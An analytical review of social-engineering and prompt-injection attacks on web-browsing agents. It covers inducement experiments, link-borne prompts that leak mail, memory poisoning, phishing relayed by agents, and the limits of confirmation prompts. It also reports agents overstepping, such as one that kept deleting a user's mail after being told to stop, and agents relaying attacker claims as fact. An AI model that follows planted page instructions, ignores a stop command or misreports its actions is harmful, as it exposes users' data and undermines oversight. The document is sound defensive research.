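Attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often when the unsafe action seemed to fit the goal than when it conflicted with it. Whether the page contradicted the background changed the success rate by only two or three points. This complicates OpenAI's comparison with spotting a lie without context, because the agents in the top row had the context in their prompts and it barely affected what they did. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, say language models lack an "interruption reflex", and these agents do seem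 to have lacked whatever makes people stop when they notice a contradiction.

Context integration (76.0%) and trusted entities (75.8%) were the most effective inducements, followed by rewards (69.8%), social proof (65.2%) and urgency (62.6%). The order varied a lot between frameworks. Urgency was the most effective inducement against Browser Use (83%) but by far the least effective against Skyvern-AI (43%).

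The objective mattered more, with agents granting unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant tasks but disclosing sensitive data in 56.4%. Refusals were most common for sensitive data, which suggests that the model's training covered card numbers better than camera access. Warnings in the frameworks' prompts did little to prevent the attacks. Three of the five frameworks had instructions to be careful with risky actions or to stay within the task, and two of those three had the highest attack success rates. Skyvern-AI, for which the paper lists no safeguard, had the lowest.

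Wu and colleagues also varied parts of the pages one at a time. When they removed words such as "official" and "government" from the trusted-entity pages, success fell by 14.3% on average, and by 30.8% for Agent-E. A pop-up that appeared as soon as the page loaded worked in 54.4% of tasks, compared with 36.0% for one that appeared after the agent had clicked something, though Skyvern-AI accounted for most of the gap. An extra form field worked slightly better at the end of a form than at the beginning.

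The test pages were simple imitations, so the team also cloned pages from 26 real websites and added pop-ups that used the most effective inducements and objectives. Attack success was 12.4% lower than on the synthetic pages, which the researchers attribute to agents getting lost or crashing on complicated pages. When they counted only runs that ended in success or refusal, attack success stayed above 70%. This is a reasonable way to separate susceptibility to the attack from inability to handle the page. It implies that a more capable agent could be easier to attack, because it would reach the trap more often.

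### How much the persuasion adds

The 67.5% figure does not measure the effect of persuasion, because the main test had no version of each page that made the same request without the inducement. One of the smaller experiments included that comparison. Agents had to register a user for a course with a form that ended in an unsafe step. They took that step in 55.0% of runs with no added inducement, and in 78.4% when a note said it was needed to finish the registration.

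So the note added about 23 points, and roughly 70% of the successes would probably have happened without it. A note that referred to a different course reduced success to 48.4%, but, surprisingly, one that described the extra steps as optional raised it to 65.0%. The reported percentages all fit 12 runs per framework in each condition, or 60 altogether. With so few runs, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. The 23-point difference is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

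The high control rate is partly due to the experiment's design, because the prompts gave the agent the sensitive data that the attack targeted. One prompt supplied an ID number and then asked for help buying a computer, which gave the agent some reason to think the user expected the number to be useful. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

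Other studies with matched comparisons also find that persuasion increases an already high compliance rate. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models for help making regulated drugs, with and without classic persuasion techniques. Across 126,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These were chats without browsing, and the persuasion came from the user, whom a model has more reason to trust than a web page.

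Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, found a much larger effect in a small open model. One agent asked another to take a step that its user had not approved. The second agent complied in 58 of 60 cases when the request appealed to an earlier, narrower agreement between the two, compared with 26 of 60 when the request did not mention the agreement. Boots found no effect from claims of authority, but the test could hardly have shown one, because the agent never made the mistake on one measure and always made it on the other, whatever the message claimed. The result is therefore weak evidence against the authority effect that Wu and colleagues found.

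The comparisons suggest that persuasion works on models, but that agents will often do something unsafe in response to a plain request on a page. Wang and colleagues' results with Atlas are consistent with this, since Atlas leaked most readily on imitation forms. A defence that looks for manipulative language may therefore miss attacks that don't use it.

It is unclear whether better models will be harder to deceive. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. *DECEPTICON* (2025) raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make agents more susceptible to deceptive page design. In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, persuasion added 16 points for the newer models and about 40 for an older one. This favours OpenAI's view, although the older model faced an easier request.

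### What SUPERVISOR checks

Wu and colleagues built a defence, SUPERVISOR, based on their two variables. It sits between the part of the agent that plans an action and the part that carries it out, and makes two checks.

To check environment consistency, SUPERVISOR uses a language model to compare the text around a button or field with the background facts in the prompt. If the prompt says to reply to one address and the page supplies a slightly different one, SUPERVISOR blocks the action. To check intention consistency, SUPERVISOR uses the user's prompt to determine, before the task begins, which actions the agent may take and how sensitive the data the agent enters may be. From lowest to highest, the three action levels are ordinary navigation, risky clicks such as downloads, and submitting or changing content. The three data levels are search terms, personal details, and identifiers such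 as card numbers. SUPERVISOR blocks anything above the permitted level.

SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, which would bring 67.5% of tasks down to about 15%. The next best defence, AGrail, reduced it by 63.9%, and safety warnings in the agent's prompt reduced it least. SUPERVISOR had only a small effect on ordinary web tasks. Agents completed 79.0% of 500 such tasks with it and 81.7% without it, and they took 7.7% longer with it. AGrail cut completion to 72.4%. The choice of model inside SUPERVISOR made almost no difference. Across seven models, attacks succeeded in 16.6% to 18.2% of a sample of 100 tasks.

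SUPERVISOR normally used GPT-4o, as did the undefended agents. The model ignored contradictions while working on a task, but could often find them when it only had to check for them. Separating the checking from the task therefore seems to be a good idea, regardless of the rest of the design.

However, these results probably overstate how well SUPERVISOR works. The researchers made the attacks by violating α or γ, the same violations that SUPERVISOR checks for. The prompts also supplied the facts it needed. In the paper's main example, a pop-up asks a job applicant for an ID number, and SUPERVISOR blocks it because the background says that the official process requires no sensitive information. Few real users would think to mention that. Without such a fact, the environment check faces the problem that OpenAI described, and only the intention check is left.

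The intention check can fail on vague requests. When a user asked the agent to complete a form, SUPERVISOR sometimes allowed personal data in general and so let through a malicious field. The team also did not test SUPERVISOR against an adaptive attacker. The checking model would be an obvious target because it also reads text from the page. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such attackers remains an open question.

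### Whether this is prompt injection

Researchers disagree about whether social engineering against agents is separate from prompt injection. Wu and colleagues present it as a separate threat that earlier work on prompt injection had neglected. They say AgentBait distorts the agent's reasoning through context "without any prompt injection or code exploitation". OpenAI has defined prompt injection since 2025 as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. In March 2026 it added that it does not regard injections that use social engineering as a new class of problem. Korgul and colleagues similarly treat persuasion as one component of an injection.

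Under the definition used here, most of AgentBait is indirect prompt injection. Some of the planted text is even an instruction, such as the note in the registration experiment telling the agent to continue with the next steps. Wu and colleagues seem to use "injection" more narrowly, for text meant to override the agent's instructions.

They have a point, because neither category contains the other. The disruptive strings of text in the TRAP study are injection, but they don't deceive anyone in the ordinary sense. "Injection" is also an odd word for "dark patterns", which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend. These designs usually target human customers, and their designers may never have thought about agents. But Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found that a single dark pattern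 swayed agents 41% of the time on average.

Boots has a workable way to handle the overlap between social engineering and prompt injection. An attempt counts as social engineering if the sender has a hostile purpose, misrepresents something that matters to the task, and relies on a social cue such as authority or obligation. A message that falsely says the user has approved an action, and tells the agent to go ahead, is both. Boots also classifies the attempt separately from its result, so an attempt still counts as social engineering if the agent sees through it.

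The label matters most when someone publishes a success rate. A company that tests its agent only against open commands could accurately report a low rate of successful prompt injection even if the agent gives a card number to any form with a field for it. Resisting social engineering and resisting injection can't be the same ability, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved so far in opposite directions between the test with social engineering alone and the test that added commands. But He et al. go too far in concluding from these tests that the two abilities are independent. The same four models did worst on both tests, and the second test can't isolate resistance to injection because it includes the first.

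## How is the user drawn into the attack?

In the Reddit attack on Comet, the user just opened a discussion and asked for a summary, as in normal use. Other attacks depend more on the user, who can play three roles. An attacker may lure the user into starting the attack, for example by sending a link. The user may be the final target, when a deceived agent passes on a false warning or a link to a fake login page. The user may also be the approver, when the product asks them to confirm an action before the agent takes it. One person can play several of these roles in the same attack.

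### Starting the attack

An attacker who plants text on a public page has to wait for an agent to find it. The attacker can avoid the wait by luring a particular user there, for example with an ordinary scam message. *Scamlexity*, by Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, describes one such attack (covered by The Hacker News in August 2025). A message that appears to come from a doctor's office offers the victim their blood test results, and the victim asks the agent to deal with it. The agent follows the link to a page with a fake CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Hidden text on the page gets the agent to click a button, which downloads a file. Guardio used a harmless file, but a criminal could have used malware.

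A link can also carry the attacker's instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to plant them on a page. Most major AI assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, and opening one puts the prompt in the assistant's input box. *CometJacking* (The Hacker News, 4 October 2025) reports that LayerX used such a link against Comet. The link looked harmless, but opening it could expose the contents of emails and the details of meetings that Comet had previously helped with.

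The security company Varonis found similar flaws in Copilot Personal, a Microsoft assistant that can fetch web pages and read a connected mailbox. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the victim clicked once on a link to a real Microsoft address, and the theft continued even if they closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another flaw. A prompt in a link would normally wait in Copilot's input box until the user pressed Enter, but Varonis found a way to make Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded, so the user only had to open the link. In tests, Copilot sent data from a connected Gmail account to an outside server. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it.

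Varonis advises people to read any prompt that appears in the box before running it. This is sensible for ordinary prompt links, but it would not have helped against CoSnitch, which gave the user no time to read anything.

Prompt links also get around the training that teaches models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. The text in a prompt link arrives where the user normally types, so it looks to the model like the user's own request. This makes prompt links a borderline case of indirect prompt injection, and a model that ignored every instruction in web pages could still follow the instructions in a prompt link. The software around the model can help more, because it can refuse to run a prompt until the user has seen it.

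Ordinary businesses already use prompt links in this way. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies hid them behind share links and buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one produced a prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Hovering over the button would have revealed the prompt, but people have little reason to check a button that seems to do what it says. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

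Varonis also got an instruction into Copilot's memory without using a prompt link. The user asked Copilot to summarize a page the researchers had prepared. Copilot produced a normal-looking summary but also saved an instruction hidden on the page. That instruction applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed the account's password. One of the planted instructions described a known software flaw as posing no risk. An attacker could use such an instruction to make Copilot falsely reassure the user who had requested the summary, long after they had forgotten the page.

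### Receiving the deception

Some attackers want something only the user can supply, such as a password the browser hasn't stored. They then use the agent mainly to pass messages to the user.

In 2025, Guardio researchers tested Comet with an email in which they posed as an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo, writing from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that Google Safe Browsing had not flagged after several days online. Comet marked the email as a to-do item from the bank and opened the link without checking it. It then prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The user saw what looked like the bank's login page, presented by their own assistant. Guardio mentions no fix and doesn't say how often it ran the test.

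An agent can also lead the user into a scam when it leaves the payment to them as a precaution. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused, in some it paid with the stored card without asking, and in others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout. In that last case, the user is on a scammer's checkout page after their agent has found the product and filled the basket. Unless the agent explains why it stopped, the user may take this as a sign that the shop is genuine.

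The clipboard attack on ChatGPT Atlas could draw the user in without any message from the agent. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, described a demonstration two days after the browser's launch in October 2025. A social media user had made a page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. If the agent clicked one, the link replaced whatever the user had copied, with no visible sign. If the user later pasted it into the address bar, they could end up on a phishing site and give away their password and login code. A person who clicked the same button would also have had their clipboard overwritten, but would at least have known that they had clicked something. When asked about the attack, OpenAI pointed to a general statement from its head of information security. Nolan reports no specific fix, and OpenAI has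 since retired Atlas.

The attacker may only want the agent to recommend something to the user. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports that four browser agents read a review page with planted text and recommended the attacker's listing in 20% to 100% of trials, depending on the product. The experiment did not include users, so it does not show how many people would have followed the advice.

### Why a relayed message may be more convincing

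A careful person who receives a phishing email can check for a wrong sender address, a link that leads somewhere unexpected, and layout or wording that looks slightly off. If an agent reads the email and tells the user that the bank needs them to log in, the user no longer sees most of these warning signs. Guardio calls this a "trust chain", in which the agent effectively vouches for the phishing page.

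The loss of these signs is easy to exaggerate. In Guardio's bank test, the user still ended up on the phishing page, where an address bar would normally show the wrong domain. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites a 2006 study that found phishing works partly because people misread security indicators and judge websites by surface features. It adds that AI-written scams contain fewer of the language mistakes that used to give them away. Those mistakes were therefore becoming less useful as a warning sign even without agents.

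The user's state of mind may matter more. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who receive an unexpected email wonder whether it is safe, while people who have given an agent a task mostly want to know whether it is done. Microsoft similarly says people don't always check an assistant's recommendation the way they would check a stranger's advice.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine tasks used indirect prompt injection. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a one-time disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something, even though the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. Only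 2.7% could say correctly what had happened. Among people who got an alert that interrupted their work when suspicious output appeared, 25% noticed something.

These percentages are hard to interpret exactly. The paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place, and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as noticing an attack, twice the overall rate of 14.1% it reports elsewhere. The percentages may be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of people.

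A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment saw the same deception without an agent. Some of it would have been hard to spot even without one. In one task, the agent inflated the price of a travel option to steer the user towards another company, and the user would have had to look up the real price to find out. The people who trusted the agent least during the tasks noticed more attacks, 23% compared with 7% for the rest. Trust may have made people careless, but noticing that something was wrong may also have made them trust the agent less.

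There is reasonable evidence that people rarely notice when an agent deceives them. But only demonstrations and a plausible argument support the claim that people trust a message more when an agent relays it than when they read it on a page. Researchers could test this claim fairly simply by showing one group a scam email and another group an agent's summary of it, then comparing how many people in each group follow the link.

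### What an attacker gains and loses compared with phishing

Phishing is effective even without agents. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026). *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that roughly 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations.

A successful attack through a browsing agent can give the attacker more than a stolen password would, because the agent may already be logged in, while the password may be useless without a login code. The attacker also has to fool only one model instead of many different people, and can practise on it in private.

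Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, published in early 2026, shows what this practice might look like. In its scenario, a fake invoice from a pet shop led the user to start the attack by asking Comet to log in and request a refund. Comet first responded to the phishing site with a loud warning. Guardio then used an automated system to revise the site after each refusal. On the fourth version, Comet entered the user's details and told the user that it had submitted the refund form, which did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes. Guardio again mentions no fix.

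Comet sometimes bought the watch from Guardio's fake shop and sometimes refused, so Guardio goes too far in arguing that a scam which fools an agent once will work on everyone who uses that agent. Defenders also benefit when many users rely on one model, because a single update can protect them all without each person having to learn about a new scam. But updates can be slow, and Copilot users waited eight months for the CoSnitch patch.

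The attacker's main risk is that the agent will recognise the scam. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had six models manage an inbox and tested them on phishing emails from old, well-known public collections. The agents caught every phishing email and complied with none. That is better than people do in simulations, but the comparison favours the agents because they may have seen the emails in training.

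The results were much worse when the researchers used emails that an automated system had tuned against particular agents. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 often failed to detect these emails and followed their instructions. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also missed many, but complied less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did comparatively well. The researchers also tested the emails on nine agents that weren't used in the tuning. Four caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which agent the victim uses. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, without sending anything, so these rates don't measure how many attacks would have succeeded in a real mailbox.

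A user who would have fallen for the scam is better off with an agent that catches it than with no agent. An attacker who sends an old scam email to a thousand people might fool none of those whose agents read it first, and some of the agents would warn their users.

Warnings can help the attacker too, because they indicate what the agent found suspicious. Guardio therefore recommends that agents stop without explaining exactly why. But a user who sees the agent stop for no apparent reason may well finish logging in to the phishing site by hand. Guardio got much of its information by intercepting the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers, which contained far more of the agent's reasoning than the user could see. It seems Perplexity could restrict that traffic and still tell the user that the site looks like phishing.

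## Why do confirmation requests not stop a determined attacker?

In a confirmation request, the agent or browser asks the user to approve an action before it happens. This comes at the fourth stage of the attack chain, after planted text has misled the agent, so in principle it works however convincing that text was. The user also knows what they wanted, which a filter can only estimate. For example, someone who asked for an out-of-office reply would realise something was wrong on seeing a resignation letter.

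Many harmful actions never trigger a confirmation request, and a request that does appear may not tell the user enough to judge the action. People who see a lot of requests stop reading them. An attacker who fails can also try again, on the same user or on thousands of others.

### The checks in use

Operator, the browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is old by now but unusually well documented. Johann Rehberger tested it and described three kinds of check in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* (2025). OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the reasons for them.

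Watch mode requires the user to supervise Operator on sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email. Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Rehberger encountered watch mode on GitHub and Outlook, and suspected that personal information on the screen triggered it, rather than a fixed list of sites.

Operator requests confirmation in the chat before it finalises something that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI's instructions to the model, which Rehberger obtained and Willison quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, require this before the final step of any such task, including deletions, appointments and messages.

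A separate dialog halts the session until the user chooses to resume. Rehberger typically saw it when Operator moved from one website to another during a complicated request. It appeared after a noticeable pause, sometimes of 20 seconds or more. The dialog probably comes from what OpenAI calls the prompt injection monitor, a program that checks the screen and pauses the agent if it detects signs of planted instructions.

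OpenAI later added a warning about links. When ChatGPT is about to open an address that OpenAI can't match to a record of public web addresses, it either tries another site or shows the user the warning. According to OpenAI, the warning says that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to open it.

Unlike the other checks, the confirmation question in the chat appears only if the model decides to ask it. An attack that misleads the model about its task may also convince it that no question is needed. An instruction to ask can fail even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told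 it to stop.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It asked in 92% of the cases that needed it. In another test, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks with no safeguards, and it made 13 mistakes. Five were hard to undo or potentially serious, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

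These are good results, but they cover mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's influence. They don't measure how often Operator asked for confirmation after an injection had misled it, or how often users then refused.

OpenAI tested injections separately, on 31 scenarios that had worked against older versions of the model. The injections succeeded in 62% of the scenarios with no safeguards, 47% with safety instructions alone and 23% against the final version. OpenAI considered only one of the injections that still succeeded truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. The monitor also caught 76 of 77 injection attempts (99%) from OpenAI's testing sessions, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (about 0.3%). After one of those sessions, OpenAI had raised the share of attempts caught from 79% to 99% in a day, so the 99% may partly reflect fixes made for those same attacks.

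In May 2025, OpenAI listed the same three checks as defences against injection for Operator's successor. That November, it described watch mode and confirmations again, but without figures, and advised users to check that each action looks right and that any information the agent shares is appropriate. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reported in September 2026 that organisations can limit which sites OpenAI's agent may use and decide when a person must confirm an action.

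In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it said it would make the automated check the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams. It justified the change largely with evidence that people review prompts badly.

### Actions that trigger no check

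Operator had instructions not to ask for confirmation before adding items to a shopping cart or taking other intermediate steps. This is reasonable, but an attack made up entirely of such steps might never trigger a confirmation request.

Some harms involve no action for the user to confirm. An agent that recommends an attacker's hotel listing, or passes on a false warning from a fake bank, has only written text to its user. The link warning covers data leaked through a URL, but OpenAI says it does not guarantee that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

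Confirmation checks can also fail to appear when they should. In OpenAI's test, Operator failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases that called for it, even without an attacker. The first time Rehberger used an injection to make Operator change a setting on his account, it did so without asking, but he could not reproduce this. He also reported to OpenAI an injection that obtained private data without the checks stopping it, which no longer seemed to work when he published.

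Companies could require confirmation for more kinds of actions, but this would interrupt people more often, nearly always for harmless ones, and make the requests that matter harder to pick out.

### What the user has to go on

OpenAI's card presents one example as a success because Operator stopped before following a link. A test user had told Operator to check their email, and the inbox contained an injection. Operator requested confirmation before proceeding, but its message repeated the attacker's story as fact. It described an email from the user with a link to a survey that the user had requested it to complete. The user's instruction had not mentioned a survey, but a busy user might assume they had forgotten about it.

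The separate dialog comes from outside the model, so it should avoid this problem. But in Rehberger's tests, it usually showed only a generic message that websites might contain conflicting instructions, without identifying the site or the text.

A confirmation request may be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the file has an ordinary name, and every word of the request is true. The user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

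One study tested how much extra information helps people review an agent's requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of confirmation prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
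| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help, although people with the fullest prompts still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The advantage of the last prompt over the plain log could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each resulted in 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

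The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in normal use, which probably made the volunteers suspicious. But the two shorter prompts left out the original instructions, which a real user would at least partly remember.

The technical detail in a confirmation request may not help the user decide whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a prompt that gave a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

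Some things are also hard for users to check, however good the confirmation prompt is. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, few people noticed that their agent was deceiving them, and an alert that interrupted the task helped a lot in some tasks and very little in others. In a web search task, where people could look at the cited page, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with a one-time disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Each task had few participants, but the difference makes sense because checking whether an email is genuine takes real work. Email is also one of the main places where browsing agents encounter attackers.

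Anthropic designed its automated reviewer with this danger in mind. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actual commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to talk it into a bad decision. A person answering a question in the chat, by contrast, gets the agent's explanation and may not see the details of the action at all.

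### What happens when people see many prompts

Long before there were browsing agents, security researchers knew that people click through warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs look familiar. They also cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Habituation isn't equally strong everywhere, though, and other research they cite found that a warning's design makes a big difference. OpenAI says one reason it doesn't restrict its agents to a list of well-known sites is that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings.

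The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The difference may mean that they examine commands less closely than plans, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, which is less of an issue with a single command.

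Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company; they knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

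Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. It is unclear from the post whether the dangerous command was timed at random, so the drop over a session might partly reflect which testers had seen that many prompts. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for an obviously dangerous command is very low.

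Many people eventually turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may just be fatigue.

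All of this evidence comes from programming, where agents ask constantly. Yan studied people outside the software industry, who are closer to the typical user of a browsing agent. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action. For another, an automated reviewer allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose to have the agent ask each time.

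The number of prompts doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the people who had to decide on all 18 actions did best. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 46% for the group with the automated reviewer and 67% for the group that wrote rules. People with fewer prompts may have assumed that the system had already dealt with anything dangerous, although the study didn't test this. A session of about 11 minutes is also probably too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts.

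Yan's agent was overeager and nobody was attacking it, so these rates don't carry over directly to injection. People might have welcomed some of its extra actions. For example, 88% of the group that decided on everything let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% of the same group let it read their bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do.

Even a fully attentive supervisor can miss what the agent missed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people do some tasks themselves on websites with manipulative designs, and supervise recordings of Operator doing others. While supervising, they tended to look only at what the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and one said they had not seen the others. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why it had made its choices.

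### Why trying again works

A check that stops most attacks can still fail against someone who tries many times. The attacker can spread the same text widely, or revise it after every failure, as Guardio did with the phishing site that eventually fooled Comet. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

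A simple calculation shows how much repetition matters. The figures are invented. Suppose that 2% of attempts deceive the model into trying a harmful action. A check appears for 90% of these actions, and users approve 30% of what they are asked about. The attack then succeeds in the 10% of cases with no check, plus 30% of the remaining 90%:

0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.0074

So 0.74% of attempts succeed, or about one in 135. If the attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

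1 − (1 − 0.0074)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

The attacker has about a 77% chance of success against a system that stops more than 99% of attempts. The next table changes only the share of harmful requests that users approve. The 55% rate is roughly that of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who were given the short description, and the 86% rate is roughly that of Anthropic's testers. The other figures are still invented.

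| Harmful requests that users approve | Success per attempt | At least one success in 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.38% | 53% |
| 30% | 0.74% | 77% |
| 55% | 1.19% | 91% |
| 86% | 1.75% | 97% |
| No checks at all | 2.00% | 98% |

Even if users refused every confirmation request for a harmful action, the attacker would still have a one-in-three chance of success, because 10% of the harmful actions produce no request. Better prompts and more careful users can't prevent those unconfirmed actions.

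Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker sends one identical message to 200 people who use the same agent, and that 2% of such messages deceive the model every time while the rest never do. The chance of any success is then about 2%, compared with 77% if the attempts were independent. But if the message does work, it will succeed against about 74 of the 200 people. The average number of victims is about 1.5 in both cases, so dependence makes a successful attack less likely but increases the number of people it harms.

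Users also differ from each other. An average approval rate of 30% could mean that 30% of users approve everything and the rest refuse everything. In that case, 200 attempts against one randomly chosen user would succeed at least once about 53% of the time. An attacker with many potential victims would do better, because some of them are bound to approve everything.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the 77% calculated for independent attempts. If the success rate per attempt doubled after the first hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 200 would rise to about 89%. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. A user who has refused one strange request may stop the agent altogether, and the company may update its monitor. The 77% is therefore only an illustration, and measuring the real figure requires testing repeated attacks against actual products.

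### What the checks are still good for

The same invented figures also support keeping confirmation requests. With the checks, an attacker would need 94 independent attempts for an even chance of success, up from 35 without them. The checks would also prevent 63% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a large benefit to the people who would have been victims. OpenAI's card calls confirmations and the other safeguards against mistakes "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right.

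The studies also contain evidence of this benefit. Most of Rehberger's attempts to make Operator change account details failed because it asked him first. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. Even the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment led people to refuse 45% of unsafe requests.

Tang and colleagues also found that supervision had advantages despite the narrowed attention. In ten of the 16 tasks, people avoided manipulative designs more often when they supervised Operator than when they browsed alone. They did so equally often in four tasks and less often in two. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the supervisors, because it compared them with people working alone rather than with Operator working alone. The samples were also small, with only about 11 people doing each task in each condition. But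 participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this protected them even from manipulations they hadn't noticed.

Checks also make harm harder to hide. An attacker who triggers a request risks having the user refuse and report it, and one report can lead to a fix for everybody. The link warning is meant to stop the agent from leaking data without the user's knowledge. A user who approves the request loses this protection and may also take the blame. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear rules on liability, responsibility will fall on users, who are least able to manage the risk.

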